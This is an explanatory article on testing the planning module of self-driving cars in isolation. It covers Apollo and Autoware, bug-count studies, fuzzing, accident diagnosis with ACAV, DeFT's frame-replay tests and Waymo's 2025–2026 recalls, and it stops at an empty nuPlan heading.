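# Scenario-based testing of the planning module in self-driving cars

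## How a self-driving system is divided and what its planner does

The planning module, or planner, is the part of a self-driving car's software that takes a route and a description of the surroundings and decides where the car will be over the next few seconds and how fast it will go. In scenario-based testing, testers put the planner into a scenario, which is a stretch of traffic over time, and look at how it responds. They call the self-driving car under test the ego vehicle. If a van cuts in front of a self-driving taxi in a test, the taxi is the ego vehicle and the van is part of the scenario.

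Developers build a self-driving car for a limited range of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). For example, a taxi service might have an ODD of one city center, at speeds below 60 km/h, with no snow. The standard scale of driving automation, from the engineering society SAE, uses the ODD to separate its top two levels. A Level 4 system does all of the driving inside its ODD, including responding to failures, and a Level 5 system would do the same without that limit (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, 2022). Much of the public research on testing uses Apollo, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Autoware, which began at Nagoya University in Japan. Both are open-source systems that aim at Level 4. Their code and manuals are public, so outsiders can see exactly what one part of the software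 passes to the next.

### From sensors to steering

A self-driving system usually has five parts: localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose the ego vehicle is 40 meters from an intersection where its route turns right. The traffic light is red. A pedestrian is standing at the corner, and a car is approaching from the left.

Localization works out where the ego vehicle is. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) compares Apollo and Autoware and finds that they use broadly the same method. Each system uses satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), matches the lidar data against a stored map, and merges the estimates with a statistical filter. According to Autoware's *Planning* page, one message then gives the ego vehicle's position, orientation and velocity, and a second gives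 its acceleration.

Perception turns the data from cameras, lidar and radar into a list of objects and the state of the traffic lights. Autoware's *Perception* page lists the fields. Each object has an identifier, a probability that it exists, one of twelve class labels (such as "car", "bicycle", "animal" or "unknown"), a shape, and a position, velocity and acceleration with their uncertainties. The pedestrian at the corner might become a cylinder 0.6 meters across, labeled "pedestrian" with a probability of 0.9, standing still at a certain point on the map. The red light becomes a color, a shape, a status such as steady or flashing, and a confidence.

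Autoware's planner receives no camera images, but it does receive some fairly raw data, including the lidar points that are not ground and a grid that marks which patches are probably occupied and which ones the sensors cannot see. Autoware's *Planning component design* reserves the lidar points for emergency stops and other safety functions, and Autoware's developers plan to replace them with a format that does not depend on the sensor.

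Prediction adds each object's possible future movements to the list. According to Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview*, one obstacle can have several predicted trajectories, each with its own probability. The pedestrian might have a 0.7 chance of staying on the curb and a 0.3 chance of stepping onto the crosswalk. In Apollo, prediction is a separate module. In Autoware it is part of perception, and Tang and colleagues draw it inside planning in their general diagram. A test of "the planner alone" may therefore include the prediction software or leave it out, depending on the system.

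Next comes the planner itself. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, a method for extracting planner tests from simulated drives in Apollo, write its input as a frame:

$$F = \langle m_{\text{routing}},\ m_{\text{localization}},\ m_{\text{traffic light}},\ m_{\text{pred}} \rangle$$

The four messages contain the route, the ego vehicle's location, the state of the lights, and the obstacles' predicted movements. The planner also looks up lanes and road markings in a detailed map. It outputs a trajectory, which Huai and colleagues write as a list of points ⟨x, y, t⟩, each giving a place and the time the ego vehicle should reach it. An Autoware trajectory usually covers 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it has about a hundred points, each of which also includes a speed and an acceleration. As the ego vehicle approaches the red light, the points would get closer together and end at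 the stop line.

The control module turns the trajectory into commands. Autoware sends the vehicle a target angle for the front tires and a rate for turning them, along with a target velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). It leaves out pedal positions, which are specific to each model of car. Apollo's control module issues lower-level commands for throttle, brake and steering. After the car moves a little, its sensors take new readings and the process repeats.

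Each module runs at its own rate, without waiting for the others, and publishes its results on a shared message bus that the other modules read. At the start of each planning cycle, the planner takes the latest message of each kind it has received, so the traffic-light message it uses may be a little older than the location message.

### Inside Apollo's planner

General accounts split planning into three jobs, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists as path planning, behavior planning and motion planning. Path planning, which Tang and colleagues call route planning, finds a way from the origin to the destination. Behavior planning chooses a maneuver, such as a lane change, and motion planning works out a trajectory for it. Apollo has a separate routing module for path planning, so its planner handles behavior and motion planning.

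*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels in the planner of Apollo 7.0.0. A scene is a general driving situation, such as following a lane. A stage is one step in handling that situation. A task is a small computation that many stages share. On every cycle, the planner selects a scene and runs the tasks of that scene's current stage in order.

Apollo 7.0.0 has 14 scenes. One is for ordinary lane following. Seven are for intersections: going straight at a traffic light, turning left at one, turning right at one, two kinds of stop sign, a yield sign, and an intersection with neither lights nor signs. Three are for parking (pulling over at the destination, parking in a set space, and rejoining the road), two are for emergencies, and one is for turning around at a dead end. The number changes with the version and the method of counting. Jung and colleagues, who call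 the scenes "scenarios", counted 12 using documentation for the later Apollo 10.0.

The choice of scene depends on the ego vehicle's state, including its location and destination, and on fixed features such as signs, lights and road layout. Other traffic does not affect the choice. If a car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle during lane following, the scene is still lane following, and the stages and tasks must handle the car.

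At the intersection described above, the planner leaves lane following and selects the scene for an unprotected right turn at a traffic light. "Unprotected" means that the signal does not hold back all conflicting traffic, so the ego vehicle has to find its own gap. The scene has three stages:

1. In the stop stage, the planner brings the ego vehicle to a halt at the stop line.
2. In the creep stage, it edges the ego vehicle into the intersection.
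3. In the cruise stage, it takes the ego vehicle through the intersection, after which lane following can resume.

A fault could occur at any of these points. For example, the ego vehicle might creep too far into the path of the car from the left, or it might get stuck because the planner never switches from creeping to cruising.

The tasks are of two types. Deciders settle low-level choices, such as which side of an obstacle to pass, and optimizers improve the trajectory. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, give the mathematics of an early version, which found the path first and then the speed. It measured positions along the lane (s) and sideways from a reference line (l). The path step looked for the function l = f(s) with the lowest total cost:

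$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{smooth}} + C_{\text{obs}} + C_{\text{guidance}}$$

The smoothness term penalizes sharp bends, and the guidance term penalizes straying from an ideal line, usually the center of the lane. The obstacle term is zero while an obstacle is far away, grows as the path gets closer to it, and becomes very large inside a safety buffer. Fan and colleagues treated traffic rules as hard constraints, which could not be traded off against these terms.

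The speed step then plotted distance along the chosen path against time. A car that will cut in 40 meters ahead in 2 seconds blocks a region of that graph, and the ego vehicle's speed curve must pass below the region to yield or above it to overtake. In both steps, the planner first found a rough answer by comparing chains of sampled points (dynamic programming) and then smoothed it (quadratic programming). Fan and colleagues wanted trajectories that reached at least 8 seconds or 200 meters ahead. They also wanted the system to react to an emergency within 100 milliseconds, compared with the 300 milliseconds they gave for a normal human driver.

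Some current systems merge perception, planning and control into a single trained network, which Tang and colleagues call an end-to-end module. Autoware 2.0 keeps its planner separate but lets users replace the rule-based planner with a learned one, the Diffusion Planner. The planning component's outputs stay the same.

### How engineers usually test perception

Perception tests mostly use recordings. A common source is *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset of 1,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long, collected in Boston and Singapore. Human annotators drew a 3D box around every object in two frames per second. A detection program receives the sensor data and returns its own boxes, each with a class and a confidence. The program's box counts as correct if its center lies within a set distance of the center of a labeled object of the same class.

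Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labeled objects that the program found. A program that returns only its highest-confidence boxes tends to have high precision and low recall. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision is roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect score is 1. nuScenes averages it over ten classes and four matching distances, from 0.5 to 4 meters. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) reports 0.596 for a trained detector that uses only lidar, and 0.630 after its boxes were checked against camera images. The paper also notes that the nuScenes classes exclude police vehicles, so a program loses points for drawing a good box around a police car.

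### Basic terms for planner tests

A module test runs one part of the software alone on inputs the tester supplies. For the planner, the tester could feed in a single stored frame from the red light and read the resulting trajectory. A system test runs the whole driving software, or most of it, in a simulator or a real car. In a simulated version of the right turn, the simulator would move the pedestrian and the other car, generate inputs for Apollo, and use Apollo's control commands to move the ego vehicle. The tester first has to describe the scenario, in anything from a plain English sentence to a file with exact speeds and positions.

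In an open-loop test, the tester scores the output, but the output does not change what happens next. For example, a tester might play a recording of a human driver waiting at the red light and compare each trajectory from the planner with what the driver did. Even if the planner chooses to run the light, the next frame still shows the car at the stop line. The nuScenes score for perception is also open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle carries out the plan, and the next input depends on the result. If the planner brakes late for the pedestrian in a simulator, the pedestrian is closer in the next frame. Driving on a real road is also closed-loop, and Fan and colleagues use the term for the roughly 68,000 kilometers that Baidu's planner had covered by May 2018.

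A module test can be open-loop or closed-loop. In a closed-loop test, a simple simulator can give the planner a list of objects directly, without running perception software, and then move the ego vehicle along the planned trajectory.

Finally, a test needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed. A simple oracle fails any run in which the ego vehicle hits something. Kim and colleagues used three oracles, which check for collisions, for an ego vehicle that stops moving, and for failure to complete the drive. Planner tests seldom have a single right answer, unlike perception tests, where human labels supply one for every frame. As Kim and colleagues note, a driving system that approaches a stationary vehicle from behind might reasonably wait, change lanes, or pull out briefly and return. Their oracles accept any of these maneuvers as long as the run avoids the three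 failures.

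## The argument for testing the planner separately

A test of the whole driving system already exercises the planner, so separate planner tests need a justification. The case for them rests on four premises:

1. Planners make mistakes even when perception has described the surroundings correctly.
2. A good perception score is no evidence that the planner works.
3. A test of the whole system can hide a planner fault, or can end in a failure without revealing which module caused it.
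4. A planner test costs less, because nobody has to simulate camera images or lidar data.

### Planner faults when perception is right

In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) searched the public code histories of Apollo and Autoware up to July 2019 for accepted code changes with words such as "fix" or "bug" in the title or tags. Two of the researchers independently read each change and recorded the bug's cause, its effect, and the component that contained it. Of the 499 bugs they found, 135 were in planning, more than in any other component, and 83 were in perception.

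Many of the 499 bugs had little to do with driving, such as installation problems, display errors and mistakes in the manuals. Garcia and colleagues therefore also counted the bugs that directly affected how the car drives, such as wrong speeds, poor lane positioning and failures to stop. There were 140 of these, and 90 were in planning. In one Autoware case, the steering became unstable when the car reached its last waypoint. The study's figures for perception add up to only 12 driving bugs. Perception bugs more often made the software crash (20) or fail to build (19).

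Such a count includes only bugs that somebody found and fixed, so the totals partly reflect where developers look. Garcia and colleagues raise this point about Apollo and Autoware. Apollo had 100 of the 140 driving bugs, which may only mean that its developers worked harder on them. Planning had more bugs than perception overall only because of Apollo, where the count was 93 to 30. In Autoware, perception had more, 53 to 42. The method may also undercount perception failures. If a neural network misses pedestrians at dusk, developers might retrain it on new data without making a code change labeled "fix".

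*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a later and larger count, covering 1,331 fixes to Apollo and Autoware up to November 2023. It gives no simple total for each module, but it classifies many of the algorithms that the fixes affected. Of these, 286 were in planning and navigation and 39 in perception and sensing. The largest planning group, with 82, was evasive action, such as steering around an obstacle. Autoware accounted for 993 of the 1,331 fixes, so this result does not depend on Apollo.

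Chen and colleagues kept only fixes that changed a single file, so their study leaves out larger repairs. They suggest that Autoware has so many path-planning fixes because its planning module is larger than Apollo's and takes more contributions from outside developers. A larger module with more contributors will produce more fixes even if it fails no more often on the road. Both studies also cover old versions of open-source software, and Chen and colleagues warn that closed commercial systems may have different patterns.

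A more basic gap in this evidence is that a mistake in the planning code does not show that perception was right when the car went wrong. Individual cases are more useful for showing that, and Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe several in *DriveFuzz*. DriveFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters a piece of software's inputs to provoke failures. It varies the route, the weather, slippery patches on the road, and the movements of vehicles and pedestrians in the CARLA simulator. It runs a whole driving system in each scenario and checks for collisions, traffic violations and cars that get stuck.

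The researchers used it on Autoware and on Behavior Agent, a driving system that comes with CARLA. They found 30 new bugs in the two systems and traced each one by hand. Seventeen were in planning, eight in perception, four in control and one in sensing.

In some of the planning cases, perception had done its job:

- A vehicle cut in front of the Autoware car. The lidar detected it and perception identified it as a vehicle, but the planner did not command a stop.
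- Vehicles approached the Autoware car from the side or from behind. Perception reported them, but the planner considered only objects ahead, so the car made no attempt to get out of the way.

Behavior Agent's planner had faults that better perception would not fix. It looked for obstacles only in its own lane, so it hit vehicles when it turned at an intersection or entered a roundabout. It also treated stop signs as red lights and waited for them to turn green.

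| Count | Planning | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo bugs, to July 2019 | 93 | 30 |
| Autoware bugs, to July 2019 | 42 | 53 |
| Bugs that affected driving, both systems, to July 2019 | 90 | 12 |
| Algorithms affected by fixes, both systems, to November 2023 | 286 | 39 |
| New bugs from fuzzing Autoware and Behavior Agent | 17 | 8 |

The fuzzing results depend on the scenarios used, though not on which bugs developers chose to fix. DriveFuzz makes driving harder largely by moving vehicles and pedestrians around, which probably strains the planner more than perception. None of these counts measures the share of failures on real roads that come from planning, but the individual cases are enough to support the premise, which is a much weaker claim.

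### What a perception score leaves out

Suppose a developer replaces a car's planner with one that never brakes. The recorded frames in the perception test stay the same, perception draws the same boxes, and the score does not change. In simplified form, a perception score over N frames is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} q(\hat{y}_t, y_t)$$

where ŷ is the list of objects that perception returned for a frame, y is the list that human annotators made, and q measures how well they match. The planner does not appear in the formula. A drive works differently:

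$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\ p(x_t),\ o_t)$$

The situation on the road depends on what the planner and the other road users do. If the planner brakes half a second late at 15 meters per second, the car is 7.5 meters closer to the obstacle than it should be. A recording of a careful driver may not include that situation.

Other road users also react to the ego vehicle. An oncoming driver may slow down to let it through if it edges into an intersection, or may speed up and go first if it hangs back. A recording contains only one of these outcomes.

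A tester also cannot score a plan against a single label, since several plans may be acceptable. This supports the premise but also makes planner tests harder to build. In their 2022 survey, Tang and colleagues call testing the planner independently "a challenging task", mainly because the planner is so closely tied to perception and control. The control module uses the planner's output only as a reference, so the car's observed motion does not exactly match the planned trajectory. They found relatively few studies of planner testing, all of which either used a dedicated path planner or assumed perfect perception and control. Several of the proposed measures were also specific to one planner, and Tang and colleagues could not say whether those measures would work on others.

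The difficulty of building a good planner test is a serious practical objection, though it has weakened somewhat since 2022 as methods such as Huai and colleagues' DeFT have appeared. It is still not a reason to accept the perception score, which would be the same for any planner.

### How whole-system tests obscure a fault

System tests do find planner faults, including all of the DriveFuzz examples. The argument for testing the planner separately is that system tests miss some faults and leave the source of others unclear.

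A fault in one module can prevent another from being tested. Kim, Liu and colleagues found that Autoware's perception module detected traffic lights, stop signs and speed signs but failed to tag them correctly, so the car could not respond to them. Until those bugs were fixed, a system test could not show whether the planner handled a red light properly. The Autoware car also stopped permanently at the bottom of a steep hill, where its lidar registered the flat road ahead as a massive obstacle. Any planner fault that would have appeared later on that route stayed hidden. In a planner test, the tester can give the planner the correct light or an empty road and continue the test.

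When a failure appears, someone has to work out where it came from. In one DriveFuzz run, the car drifted wide on a left turn and crashed into a building. Autoware had issued commands to steer further and further left, but CARLA had not applied them properly, so the fault was in the simulator. For each failure, Kim, Liu and colleagues replayed the recorded messages and checked the sensor readings, perception's interpretation of them, the planned path, and the control commands.

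Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, tried to automate this work for Apollo 7.0. They ran a testing engine for two days and obtained 1,260 one-minute recordings, 131 of which contained accidents. They excluded 21 in which the ego vehicle had already stopped at its destination or another vehicle had hit it from behind. Their program, ACAV, then analyzed the remaining 110 as follows:

1. It splits the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and discards stretches where nothing relevant is nearby. In the experiment, this removed 62% of the material before the accidents and kept 94% of the safety-critical frames.
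2. It flags frames that break rules based on California's driver handbook and traffic laws. One rule forbids overtaking at an intersection.
3. For each flagged frame, it uses the later part of the recording to reconstruct what the other vehicle actually did. It places this on a graph of distance against time, next to Apollo's prediction and Apollo's planned speed.
4. It checks for causes in a fixed order. It starts with prediction: whether Apollo had marked the other vehicle as one to ignore, or had predicted the wrong path for it. If the prediction was right, it checks the planner's choice of maneuver and then its choice of speed. If the plan was free of collisions, it checks whether the car failed to follow the plan, for example because it skidded.

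One of the accidents shows why this is hard to do by eye. Apollo overtook a vehicle near an intersection after failing to predict the path of a second vehicle. By the time its prediction was correct, the ego vehicle was traveling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 meters from the second vehicle. The planner then correctly decided to yield, but there was no room left to do so. ACAV reported a wrong prediction, an improper decision to overtake, unsuitable planned speeds and some skidding, whereas a collision oracle would have reported only the collision.

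ACAV identified causes in 103 of the 110 accidents, and the other seven were minor scrapes. Across the 103, it counted:

- 26 cases of wrongly judging which vehicles mattered
- 51 wrong predictions of a vehicle's path
- 17 bad choices of maneuver
- 67 cases of unsafe speed planning
- 103 cases of a car that did not follow its plan

The last figure is so high because every accident took place in simulated rain or snow. Without that figure, there are still 161 causes for 103 accidents, and prediction and planning are mixed together.

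Sun and colleagues tested the accuracy of these diagnoses by putting eight known faults into Apollo, one at a time, and collecting 1,206 more accidents. ACAV was right in 96% of the accidents with a prediction fault and 86% of those with a planning fault. Planning faults were harder to diagnose because they tend to cause other problems. For example, a planner that always overtakes also drives fast, and the car then skids on a wet road. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the eight faults do not reflect real faults in driving software.

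Although ACAV can sort out most accidents afterward, a system test plus ACAV cannot fully replace a planner test. ACAV needs an accident to analyze, so it cannot reveal a planner fault masked by another module. It also has no category for perception mistakes, and it can only use what the system records. Autoware's messages had no field for how much attention each vehicle should get or for the chosen maneuver, so ACAV could not find those two kinds of cause there. A planner test avoids much of the work of finding the cause, because the tester already knows that the inputs were right.

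### Faults that appear only when layers run together

Kim, Liu and colleagues built DriveFuzz because they thought researchers were paying too much attention to individual layers. They argue that a small perception error might look harmless in a perception test and still cause the planner to fail, and that two small errors can combine to cause an accident. They give two examples from Autoware.

In the first case, Autoware's perception module measured the distance to an obstacle from the center of the car, and the planner did not allow for the car's size. This caused no visible trouble on a straight road, but on a turn with an obstacle partly blocking the way, the edge of the bumper hit the obstacle. Whether a planner test would catch this depends on how the tester sets it up. If the simulator checks for collisions using the car's full outline and supplies distances measured from the center,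 as Autoware's perception does, the bumper hits the obstacle in the test too. If the tester assumes that distances start at the bumper and supplies those, the planner may well pass.

The second example is harder to answer. Autoware's control software steers toward a point some distance ahead on the planned path, and the default setting put that point too far away, so on a sharp right turn at low speed the car cut the corner and drove over the curb. The perception module then failed to identify the fences and street lights in the car's path, and the car hit them. The plan was sound, so a planner test that moves the ego vehicle exactly along the planned trajectory would never produce this accident.

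The objection is correct, so planner tests can't replace system tests, but it isn't an argument against using both. The same fuzzing campaign found planners that failed to respond to vehicles that perception had correctly reported. A test of the planner alone could reproduce this failure by giving the planner a short list of objects as input.

### What the tests cost

The claim that planner tests need less computing is plausible, but the published figures cover only one side of the comparison. Kim, Liu and colleagues ran four simulations at once on a server with eight graphics cards, with one card for each copy of the simulator and one for each copy of the driving system. Because the simulation could run slower than real time, they made the driving system follow the simulator's clock. Sun and colleagues needed two days to run 1,260 one-minute tests, or 21 hours of driving. The two days include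 the time their testing engine spent choosing scenarios.

Neither team ran the same scenarios with the sensors left out, so these figures do not show how much computing time a planner test would save. The saving is limited because the planner still has to run. If rendering and perception took 75% of the computing time, removing them would reduce the time per test by a factor of at most four, or at most twenty if they took 95%.

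Computing is also only part of the expense. Engineers have to build the connection that supplies objects to the planner and update it whenever the message format changes. They should, however, spend less time tracing failures, which Kim, Liu and colleagues did by hand for more than 30 bugs. Of the four premises, this one has the weakest published support. It is also the least necessary to the argument, since a test that finds otherwise hidden faults may be worth running even if it saves no money.

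### Waymo's recalls

All of the evidence so far comes from open-source software, where researchers can read every message. Outsiders know much less about failures in commercial service. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, issued several software recalls in 2025 and 2026. In the United States, manufacturers report recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on a standard form that has a heading for the cause. However, the public information does not establish whether the planner or another module was at fault in any of the cases below.

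US drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus shows its red lights and stop arm. In October 2025, after media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That December, Waymo described cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then proceeded while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In the same description, Waymo mentioned features that keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles".

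More than one fault could produce this behavior. The perception system might have lost track of the stop arm, or the planner might have received the right information and started the car moving anyway. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, lists the probable cause of the incidents in Austin, Texas, as still to be determined. Waymo updated the software in 3,067 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA began a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

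Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026, after 13 drove into freeway sections closed for construction. According to the recall report, as described in Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*, six cars in Phoenix in April did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

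NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) leaves the cause blank and lists the entire driving system as the component. So does NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, which concerns a flooded road. However, The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, the system either failed to detect the closure signs or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. In a system like Apollo or Autoware, the first would usually be a perception failure and the second a planning decision. Neither explanation names a module, though, and Waymo may divide its software differently.

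The problem came back in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. Another three followed on November 9, three days after Waymo updated its software to keep cars away from closed lanes. None of the incidents involved a collision or injury. The new recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which includes both seeing a closure and acting on it.

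Waymo's other November recall followed a collision and concerns cars that did not stay stopped when an officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, the car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed the software update on November 6.

This case does not divide neatly between perception and planning. The system has to retain an instruction from a person it can no longer detect. A developer could have perception keep the officer on the list of objects, or have the planner keep the car stopped until it receives a new signal. A planner test also needs a way to represent the signal. The object list that Autoware's planner receives gives each object's class, shape and movement, and has no obvious field for a raised hand.

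A tester could still turn all three cases into planner tests without knowing what went wrong on the road. The planner would receive data showing a correctly identified bus whose stop arm goes missing for one second, a row of cones with a slow truck alongside, or an officer who disappears behind a van. If the planner drives on, it has a fault, whether or not that fault caused the original incident. If it behaves properly, the tester still needs to run the real sensors and perception software to find out whether they would have supplied the same information. The argument therefore shows that developers need both planner tests and system tests.

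## Ways to run a planner without its perception system

A planner tested without its perception system needs another source of data on the objects around it, the traffic lights and the ego vehicle's position. The data can come from a recording of the planner's inputs on an earlier run, a simulator's internal state, or a log of real traffic.

In frame replay, the tester takes a recorded run, such as one in which a van cut in, feeds the planner its inputs from that run one frame at a time, and reads the trajectory it returns for each frame. The test can show that a certain input leads to a bad trajectory, and developers can repeat it as often as they like while they look for the cause. Because the test is open-loop, meaning the planner's trajectories don't affect later frames, it can't show how the encounter would end.

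An object-level simulator gives the planner the true list of objects and runs in closed loop, so it can show whether the ego vehicle crashes and whether a change to the planner prevents the crash. In *PlannerForge*, Gao, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran planners this way on 2D scenarios and used language models to adjust the weights in a planner's cost function. Across 400 scenarios, the adjustments raised the success rate from 50.4% to 70.2% and cut the collision rate from 19.0% to 8.4%. These runs didn't use a perception system, so better sensing can't explain the improvement.

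A log-based simulator starts from a recording of real traffic. The planner controls the car that made the recording, called the ego vehicle, while the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a driving model that reacts to the ego vehicle. The tester gets real roads and realistic starting positions without having to write a scenario. However, if the planner brakes sooner than the human driver did, a replayed car behind the ego vehicle will not react and may hit it. A reactive car would slow down, but then the result depends on how well the driving model imitates human drivers.

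### Collisions that come and go

A closed-loop test can be flaky, meaning it passes on one run and fails on the next. Huai and colleagues describe a flaky test of Apollo in which a stationary vehicle blocks the ego vehicle's lane and another vehicle is waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 simulations, the ego vehicle drove around the stationary vehicle and stopped well behind the waiting one. In the other four, it pulled up alongside the waiting vehicle, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit the vehicle it had cut off.

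Sometimes the simulator makes tests flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several processes running at once) as possible causes. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky.

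The driving system's own timing can also cause the problem. Apollo's planner uses the latest messages it has received, so a delay of a few milliseconds can leave it with a slightly older position for the ego vehicle. It then returns a slightly different trajectory, the car ends up in a slightly different place, and the difference can grow. This can happen even if the planner always gives the same output for the same input.

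Flaky tests make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If a collision occurs in one run out of five, a single clean run after a repair is weak evidence that it worked. Developers would need 14 clean runs in a row before the chance of an unrepaired planner doing as well fell below 5%.

### How DeFT rebuilds the planner's inputs

DeFT avoids the problem by keeping the planner's inputs fixed. It takes a system test that ended in a collision and turns each planning cycle into a separate small test. The input to each test is the frame (route, location, traffic lights and predictions) that the planner processed in that cycle.

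One way to get the frames is to add code to the planner that saves them. Huai and colleagues tried this and found that it added about 50 milliseconds to a planning cycle that typically takes 220. A delay of that size could change the drive that the tester wants to record. DeFT instead records the messages on the shared bus, which adds no measurable delay, and works out afterward which ones the planner used. For a trajectory published at time $t_P$, it does the following:

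1. It keeps the messages of the types that the planner reads and discards any published after $t_P$.
2. It estimates the time $t_F$ at which the planner assembled its frame. This must fall between the message that triggered the planning cycle, such as a new prediction, and $t_P$. DeFT picks a random moment in that interval.
3. For each type of message, it chooses one published before $t_F$. The newest is the most likely choice, but messages take time to arrive, so DeFT gives older ones a smaller chance. It never goes back to a message older than the one in the previous frame.
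4. It runs the planner on the frames in their original order, because the planner carries some internal state from one cycle to the next.

For example, suppose a prediction triggers the planner at 10.00 seconds, the trajectory appears at 10.22, and there are location messages from 9.99, 10.05 and 10.30. The planner can't have used the last message, because it came after the trajectory. If DeFT estimates that the planner assembled the frame at 10.03, it also rules out the message from 10.05 and uses the one from 9.99 or an older one.

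DeFT then checks its reconstruction by comparing the new trajectory P′ with the recorded trajectory P. It interpolates P′ so that both have points at the same times, and calculates

$$d(P,P') = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{|P|}\left[(x_i-x'_i)^2+(y_i-y'_i)^2\right]}$$

DeFT keeps the frame as a test if the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold. The formula combines the errors at all the points rather than averaging them, so the distance can be larger than the error at any single point. If a trajectory has 100 points and each is off by 0.7 meters, the distance is 7 meters.

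Frame replay also needs a different oracle, because the collision oracle in a system test checks where the ego vehicle went, and in frame replay the vehicle doesn't move. DeFT therefore searches the recorded trajectories for one that would have put the ego vehicle at the point of the collision at the time it happened. If there is one, the car was following its plan when it crashed, and DeFT labels that trajectory as faulty. The converted test fails if the planner produces the faulty trajectory again, to within the threshold, for any of the frames.

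### How well the tests reproduce failures

Huai and colleagues used eight existing scenario generators to produce 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, 658 of which ended in a collision. They then compared nine reruns of the system tests with nine reruns of DeFT's planner tests.

| Result | System tests | DeFT's planner tests |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reproduced in each rerun, out of 658 | 564 to 598 | 658 |
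| Failures reproduced in every rerun, out of 658 | 471 | 658 |
| Trajectories reproduced exactly, out of 231,463 | 1,116 on average | 224,888 |
| Trajectories reproduced to within 6.99 meters, out of 231,463 | 166,729 on average | 229,915 |

Each rerun of the system tests reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, but only 72% recurred in every rerun. DeFT's tests reproduced the faulty trajectory every time. The criteria differ slightly, since a system test has to end in another collision, whereas a DeFT test only has to produce the trajectory that led to the original collision.

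The figures for exact matches overstate the practical gap, because a rerun can repeat a collision without matching every point of every trajectory. Huai and colleagues chose the 6.99-meter threshold because, in reruns that repeated the collision, three-quarters of the trajectories were within that distance of the original. By that standard, the average rerun reproduced 72% of the trajectories, and DeFT reproduced 99%.

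The method also worked on Autoware. The median distance between DeFT's trajectories and the originals was zero, compared with 0.31 to 0.87 meters for reruns of the system tests. This was a fairly easy trial, because in many of the scenarios the ego vehicle drove straight ahead with little traffic around it.

Reproducing a failure with DeFT's tests took 44% to 78% less time than rerunning the system test until the failure came back, not counting the time needed to extract the tests. With extraction included, DeFT took 6% to 13% less time than a single run of the system test for six of the seven generators with published figures, and 5% more for the seventh. Most of the benefit therefore comes from not having to repeat flaky tests. The system tests used a light simulator built into Apollo, so the results provide little evidence about the time needed to render sensor data.

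### What a DeFT test can miss

A DeFT test passes whenever the planner doesn't repeat the old faulty trajectory, even if the new one is just as bad. For example, a planner might pass a stopped car on the left and hit a cyclist, then, after a repair, pass on the right and hit a pedestrian. The test would still pass because the new trajectory is far from the old one.

A much smaller change can have the same effect. If the threshold is 7 meters and the trajectory has 100 points, moving every point by 1 meter gives a distance of 10 meters, so the test passes even though the ego vehicle may still hit the same cyclist. A tester could catch some of these cases by also checking each new trajectory against the recorded movements of other road users.

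Recorded frames become less relevant as the planner changes, because they show where the old planner took the car. If the new planner would have slowed down five seconds earlier, the later frames show a situation it would not have reached. Developers still need a closed-loop test to confirm that a fix works.

DeFT may also attribute a prediction error to the planner. Its frames contain the movements that Apollo's prediction module predicted for other vehicles. If the module predicts that a parked car will stay still but the car pulls out, the planner may follow a sensible trajectory into a collision, and DeFT would label that trajectory as faulty.

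Finally, the method assumes that the planner is deterministic, so that the same frames always lead to the same trajectory. The developers of Apollo and Autoware confirmed to Huai and colleagues that this is true of their planners. This assumption might not hold for a learned planner that uses random numbers, unless the tester can keep those numbers the same in every run.

### Real traffic logs in nuPlan

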